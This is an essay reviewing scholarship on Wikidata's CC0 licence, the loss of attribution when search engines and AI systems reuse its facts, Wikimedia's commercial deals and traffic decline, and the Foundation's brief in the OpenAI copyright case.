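In *The Realienation of the Commons*, McDowell and Vetter (2024) think that volunteers have good reason to be unhappy. They start from Karl Marx's idea that wage labor alienates workers because what workers make belongs to someone else and becomes a power independent of them. Wikipedia seemed to offer an escape because its volunteers choose their subjects, can use the result themselves and know that everyone else can too. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler calls this kind of shared work outside the market "commons-based peer production".

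Wikipedia's share-alike condition keeps adaptations of volunteers' work free. Wikidata offers facts taken from Wikipedia without that condition, so a company can build them into a product it owns and sell it back to the people who did the work. McDowell and Vetter call this "realienation", because volunteers lose a connection with their work that Wikipedia had restored.

They object that companies can take from the commons without adding to it, not simply that companies make money, which Wikipedia's licence also allows. They accept that metadata can't be copyrighted, so the broken promise they describe is more ethical than legal.

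Volunteers who type facts straight into Wikidata have fairly weak grounds for objecting to reuse, since they contribute under CC0 to a project whose purpose is the widest possible reuse. Someone who added the same fact to a Wikipedia infobox in 2010 has a stronger complaint, because they contributed it under share-alike and had no reason to expect that a bot would later move it to a database with different terms.

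Even Wikidata's editors may not fully understand what they have agreed to. One experienced Architect told the interviewers that people may hesitate to contribute when they learn that companies can profit and give them nothing "other than the credit". CC0 doesn't guarantee credit, though he may have been speaking loosely, and other contributors, such as Zwick-Maitreyi, clearly understand the terms. Zhang and colleagues also report that the community wants a fully open platform, which would conflict with restricting or tracking reuse.

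McDowell and Vetter rely on these same 15 interviews for evidence of how Wikidata's editors feel. Ford and Iliadis cite both works and find the realienation argument convincing, so their readers could easily count the interviews twice. Only two participants mentioned an aversion to volunteering for corporate profit. McDowell and Vetter argue from this that editors would be "equally demotivated" by knowing and by not knowing who uses their work, but nobody has measured either effect.

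The interviews also include a counterexample. Mason, one of the interviewees, had struggled with creating value for a "multi-trillion-dollar company" when he contributed to Google Map Maker. He now adds entries about women and members of minorities to Wikidata, partly because Google picks up the entries and some Wikipedia editors use Google's results to find people who need articles. His plan for narrowing Wikipedia's gender gap depends on this reuse.

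A Marxist could answer that alienation is a relationship, not a feeling, so a contented volunteer can still be alienated. This is a fair defence of part of the argument, since contributors do give up control over what others make from the data, and we don't need interviews to establish that. But McDowell and Vetter also warn that estrangement threatens the community's survival, which is a prediction about what people will do.

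The number of active Wikidata editors does not so far suggest that many are leaving. Zhang and colleagues put it at 23,000, slightly below the figure in Wikimedia Deutschland's 2025 review. The total could stay steady despite high turnover, and it excludes both people who never joined because of the licence and Wikipedia's editors, who have the stronger complaint. McDowell and Vetter themselves call for more research on why people contribute to Wikidata.

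### People who do it for a living

Some of the work on Wikidata is paid. For *Data Work in Memory Institutions*, Sinha, Acker and Li (2025) interviewed 15 people at 12 libraries, archives and museums who use Wikidata in their jobs. Eight were "providers", who upload their institution's data. Three were "acquirers", who mainly download data to improve their own catalogues, and four were "mutualists", who do both. One participant said that adding the work of a university's researchers and students to Wikidata took up 90% of the job. Another described herself as a cataloguer and Wikidata editor, and said she didn't edit in her spare time.

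Many contributors to Wikidata believe in open access to knowledge and like that no company owns it. They also have practical reasons for contributing. One university's leaders wanted to raise the profile of its research. The university was also retiring the system that held its theses and dissertations, and needed somewhere else to store their metadata.

These institutions also benefit from other people's unpaid work. One cataloguer makes sure that an author has an entry and leaves others to fill in the details. Two archivists use birth dates from Wikidata to tell apart people with the same name. Like technology companies, the institutions save money because volunteers enter facts for free, although the institutions often give data back.

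For some of the staff, Wikidata makes hidden work easier to see. The cataloguer explained that her team's records normally stay inside library systems, where few people realise how much knowledge goes into them. On Wikidata, anyone can find and reuse them. Teams can also count their contributions, and one archive made sure its executive heard about an upload of more than 500 identifiers.

Once the data leaves Wikidata, however, these professionals know little more about its use than the volunteers do. They would like to know whether it brings people to their collections, for example through search engines. Without this evidence, they find it harder to ask their managers for more time and money. Several projects had already ended or stalled for lack of staff.

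Sinha and colleagues recruited through professional networks, including one for people interested in linked data, so they probably reached more enthusiasts than a random sample would have. We can't estimate from their study what share of Wikidata's work is paid. But it does show that "unpaid and unseen" is too simple a description of that work, and Ford and Iliadis themselves mention that Wikidata creates new relations between paid and volunteer workers.

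Those relations aren't always easy. The cataloguer who calls herself a Wikidata editor has repeatedly found an administrator adding binary genders to the entries of people from her university, based on their first names or pronouns. She has reversed some of the edits and asked the administrator to stop, but has had no reply. Being able to see who made each change hasn't helped her prevent more of them.

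## What happens to facts when search engines and AI systems reuse them

Ford and Iliadis argue that when a search result shows a fact without its source, readers have no easy way to question it or get it corrected.

### One fact along the chain

Suppose editors of Italian Wikipedia cite a biography for the claim that Douglas Adams studied at St John's College. A reader can look up the biography, check the article's history to see who added the claim, object on the talk page, or edit the claim.

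A bot then copies the college into Wikidata. Wikipedia's citations aren't standardised enough for bots to copy them reliably, so the bot may record only "Italian Wikipedia" as the reference. Someone could still open the Italian article and look for the biography, unless an editor has since removed it. But if English Wikipedia's infobox shows the college, Wikipedia is in effect using itself as a source.

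Ford and Iliadis say that Wikidata has lost many citations in this way, and that its references more often point to a whole language edition of Wikipedia than to a proper source. They give no count, relying on an earlier book chapter by Ford and a 2015 opinion piece by Andreas Kolbe in The Signpost, written when Wikidata was three years old. The mechanism is plausible, but its importance depends on how many statements have an independent source, how many cite only Wikipedia and how many cite nothing. Editors can also add better references later, so even a good count from 2015 would be a poor guide to Wikidata now.

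Next, a company downloads Wikidata and merges it with data from other suppliers. CC0 allows the company to keep the name of the college and discard any reference that has survived. Ford and Iliadis write that merged facts "lose the traces of their originating statements", but they don't have to, because the owner of a knowledge graph can store a source beside every fact. Google may well do this, and so still know where a fact came from when the public no longer does. Outsiders can't tell, because Google "refuses to answer questions about how its results are garnered", as Ford and Mark Graham put it in a 2016 article that McDowell and Vetter quote.

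The knowledge panel is the first step that outsiders can observe. In the 2020 chapter, Ford describes how Google's links to Wikipedia shrank, stopped being clickable and faded to a pale grey. By then, the facts below a panel's opening paragraph tended to have no citation. But McDowell and Vetter mention a 2021 study in which Nicholas Vincent and Brent Hecht found references to Wikipedia in a majority of panels, across devices and browsers. Both findings can be right if Google credits Wikipedia for the opening paragraph but cites no source for the facts below it. In that case, a count of panels that mention Wikipedia would miss the uncited facts that worry Ford and Iliadis.

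A language model loses the source more thoroughly than a knowledge graph does. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers until it predicts text well, and none of those numbers is a record of Adams's college with a reference attached. The same fact probably appears on many web pages in the training text, so even the developers would struggle to say which page the model got it from.

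Ford and Iliadis name ChatGPT and Google's Bard among the systems that use Wikidata's content, but cite nothing for this. The evidence for Wikipedia is better. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) report that AI labs have used its text as a key resource since at least 2019. The licence for that text requires credit, yet a model trained on it can still output the name of Adams's college without any credit. A fact can therefore lose its source at this step with or without CC0.

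Ford and Iliadis conclude that uncredited reuse "effectively removes the rights of users" to question facts and change them. This overstates the effect on questioning facts, since anyone who doubts where Adams studied can consult the college's archive without knowing where Google got its answer. The claim is closer to the truth about changing them. On Wikipedia, a single sceptical reader can fix a mistake for everyone else. To fix one in a knowledge panel, that reader has to either guess which database it came from, correct it there and hope the company picks up the correction, or complain to the company and let it decide. The missing source therefore matters even if, as McDowell and Vetter believe, most casual readers would bypass Wikipedia whether or not they saw a reference.

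### The evidence that platforms rely on Wikidata

Wikidata's part in this chain depends on how much companies take from it. Ford and Iliadis first cite ten works to support its importance to search engines and voice assistants, and at least seven come from search-marketing sites. One explains how to get a brand into Google's knowledge graph without a Wikipedia page. Marketers have a strong incentive to find out what changes a panel, but they can see only the results, and some sell advice on influencing them. Ford and Iliadis also cite sources closer to the company, namely research by Google staff and a page about Google's own Knowledge Graph search tool. None of these sources gives the share of Google's facts that comes from Wikidata.

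Ford and Iliadis also write that prominent platform companies "primarily rely on the Wikidata ontology", again without a citation. This claim goes much further than saying that platforms use some of Wikidata's facts, and there is good reason to doubt it. Google was running its Knowledge Graph before Wikidata became established, so it must have started with a different system of classes. It could have switched to Wikidata's later, but that would have been a major change to a working product, and Ford and Iliadis offer no evidence that it happened.

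### Copyright in facts

Ford and Iliadis blame CC0 for much of Wikidata's invisibility. One objection is that copyright generally protects how a fact is expressed, not the fact itself. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court allowed a publisher to copy names and numbers from another company's phone book. The name of Adams's college is the same sort of information. Even McDowell and Vetter, among the sharpest critics of CC0, concede the point. If Wikidata had chosen Wikipedia's licence, Google could probably still have shown the college without credit.

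Ford's description of the panels fits this view. Google credited the opening paragraph, whose wording belongs to Wikipedia's editors, but tended not to credit the separate facts below it. It might have left those facts uncredited even if it had taken them straight from a Wikipedia infobox.

A stricter licence could still have had some effect. Since 1996, European Union law has given those who invest substantially in a database a separate right against large-scale copying, and CC0 waives that right too. Companies also avoid legal risk, and McDowell and Vetter say that share-alike terms were an obstacle to turning Wikipedia's data into products. If Wikidata had had similar terms, cautious lawyers might have told Google to give credit or to use another database. The case against CC0 depends on credit being the more likely outcome, and nobody has shown that it is.

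### Whether companies will stop needing Wikidata

Ford and Iliadis predict that companies could copy Wikidata's facts into their own databases and gradually stop depending on it. They write that Wikidata's openness "may, in the long term, result in its downfall".

This is more plausible for some facts than for others. Where Adams went to college won't change, so a company needs to copy it only once. But countries elect new presidents and companies replace their chief executives. A search company that stopped using Wikidata would have to find another supplier for these updates or pay people to make them.

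The Wikimedia Foundation now makes money by selling companies frequent updates to its data. It launched a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, in October 2021 and announced Google as the first paying customer in June 2022. In *Wikimedia Foundation Tries to Save Itself From Oblivion*, Wright (2026) reports that the foundation announced further partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Perplexity in 2026. According to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity*, the service covers Wikidata as well as Wikipedia. Free users get limited updates, while paying customers can get daily copies, a live stream of revisions, many more requests and technical support from staff. The companies already have permission to use the data, so they are paying for speed and convenience.

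These deals suggest that large companies still need Wikimedia's projects. They are weaker evidence that companies need Wikidata, because the prices are secret and Wright describes the 2026 partners as paying for Wikipedia content to train models. A company could renew its contract for the articles without using Wikidata.

### The Wikidata Embedding Project

Wikimedia Deutschland has tried to make Wikidata more useful to AI developers outside the largest companies. It launched the Wikidata Embedding Project on 1 October 2025, after a year of work with the search company Jina AI and the IBM-owned database company DataStax. According to Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), Jina AI's software turns Wikidata's statements into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar, and DataStax's database stores them.

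Suppose someone asks a chatbot which comic novelists studied at Cambridge. The developer's program can send the question to the project's search service, which looks for entries whose vectors are similar to the question's, combines them with the results of an ordinary keyword search, and ranks them by relevance. The program then gives those entries to the language model, along with the question, to use in its answer. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a chatbot use facts that volunteers added after the model's training finished.

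Reports have given both 30 million and about 120 million as the number of entries. The larger figure is the size of Wikidata as a whole, given as 119 million in the announcement. The team had converted 30 million entries into vectors, according to The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025), so the project covered about a quarter of the database at launch.

Developers can name Wikidata as the source of an answer, and Wikimedia Deutschland presents this as a gain in transparency. It doesn't say they must, and the CC0 licence makes attribution optional. If a chatbot does cite the Wikidata entry for Douglas Adams, a reader who checks a statement there may find "Italian Wikipedia" given as the reference, or no reference at all. Because Wikidata accepts statements without references, Wikimedia Deutschland is being generous when it calls the data "verified".

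The project could also make some reuse easier to see, since a small developer now has a reason to use a live Wikimedia service instead of searching a private copy. But a large company can still download everything and build its own search, and we can't know from the launch announcement how many developers would use the service.

### Fewer visitors

Wikidata could also suffer if people get their answers elsewhere and stop visiting Wikipedia, which depends on its readers for donations and new editors. In 2017, McMahon, Johnson and Hecht compared Google's results with and without Wikipedia. They concluded that Google without Wikipedia was "simply a worse search engine for many queries", McDowell and Vetter report. The three researchers also found that Google brought Wikipedia most of its page views, but that the Knowledge Graph had significantly reduced traffic to the site.

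More recent figures show the same trend. Search engines' share of Wikipedia's human traffic fell from 48% in 2022 to 36% in 2025, according to Tarkowski and Valdelli, and visits from Google fell by 22%. Human page views across all the Wikipedias were 8% lower in 2025 than in 2024. In the first five months of 2026 they fell by an average of 11.7%. May 2026 had 12.4 billion page views, the fewest in any month since the current records began in 2015.

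Automated programs now account for 35% of Wikipedia's traffic and 65% of the requests that cost the most to serve. They bring in no donations, and their operators don't necessarily pay. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation attributes the fall in human visits to generative AI and social media, and particularly to search engines that answer questions directly. The timing is consistent with his explanation, but these totals don't show how much of the fall is due to AI answers and how much to younger people's preference for video.

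All these figures are for Wikipedia. They support Ford and Iliadis's general worry about intermediaries, but they don't show that Wikidata or its licence caused the decline. An AI summary can replace a visit by paraphrasing a Wikipedia article without using Wikidata. The number of active Wikidata editors has been steady so far, but if Wikipedia loses many editors, Wikidata could later lose some too, since some people come to it through Wikipedia.

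Tarkowski, of the think tank Open Future, and Valdelli, of the Swiss chapter Wikimedia CH, warn that Wikimedia could become a "dark commons", which AI companies use heavily but neither acknowledge nor support. This outcome differs from the abandonment that Ford and Iliadis predict in that companies would still need Wikimedia, and so could have a reason to negotiate. Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that Google gave Wikimedia over $10 million before the Enterprise deal, but as gifts that it could have stopped at any time.

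They want Wikimedia to press for rules on credit and reciprocity and to help build public AI systems by 2030, rather than close off the data or simply trust that openness will work out. Wikimedia CH commissioned their July 2026 white paper to start a campaign for this plan, so the paper is partly advocacy. The traffic figures are easier to check than the claim that Wikimedia could become one of the main places where people get answers from AI.

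### Licences in court

The Wikimedia Foundation has since asked a US court to protect credit for sources in some AI answers. Its brief concerns the combined lawsuits in which The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others accuse OpenAI of using their work without permission. Microsoft is also a defendant. The main question is whether this was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

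The Foundation submitted its brief on 29 October 2026 in support of neither side. According to Rijo's *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (2026), the Foundation argues that training a model on copied text is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers is not, and should have to follow the pages' licences. For Wikipedia's text, that would mean giving credit and keeping the same open licence. The Foundation also argues that copying a page from a website shouldn't count as a "use" in itself.

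The Foundation's position on training is partly practical. Wright reports that the Foundation values language models for helping editors and for finding personal information that people have posted illegally on its sites. But by taking this position, the Foundation also gives up any claim to credit for facts a model learns in training, where the source is hardest to recover.

Judge Sidney Stein approved 56 outside briefs on 6 November, including one from the Foundation supporting neither party, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Stein had not yet decided the fair-use question when Hendrix wrote five days later.

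Wright's account of the brief discusses Wikipedia and doesn't mention Wikidata. A win for the Foundation would do little for Wikidata, because the passage Wright quotes concerns the reproduction of "expressive sources", and a statement that Adams studied at St John's has almost no expression to protect. CC0 also imposes no conditions on a chatbot's owner. If the court agreed with the Foundation, a chatbot that reproduced a paragraph from Adams's Wikipedia article would have to credit it, but one that took his college from Q42 would not. Developers wanting to avoid giving credit would then have a new reason to prefer Wikidata.

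### Data as partial and fallible

Ford and Iliadis returned to these problems with Steve Jankowski and Francesca Sidoti in *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research* (Jankowski, Ford and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a ten-point manifesto that Ford and other researchers drafted after a conference in Brisbane in June 2024. Its first point is that scholars should "map the dispossession of the commons", meaning trace how companies take Wikimedia's data and what its communities lose. The commentary repeats the charge that Google and others extract this data without attribution. That charge is too sweeping, since Vincent and Hecht found that most panels did refer to Wikipedia.

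Jankowski and colleagues are more persuasive when they object to researchers who use Wikimedia data as "ground truth" for training AI systems. Ground truth means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. If Wikidata gives the wrong gender for someone, a model scores higher for repeating the mistake than for giving the right answer. Such errors are hard to notice from the scores, which improve as the model learns to match the database.

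They ask researchers to study the data as "partial, temporary, fallible and shifting", and praise those who already acknowledge missing data, describe how they cleaned it and name the exact version of the pages they used. A researcher whose test includes Adams's college would then record the date of the Wikidata copy. The researcher could also record whether each statement had an independent reference, so that others could exclude statements that cite only Italian Wikipedia and see whether the results change.
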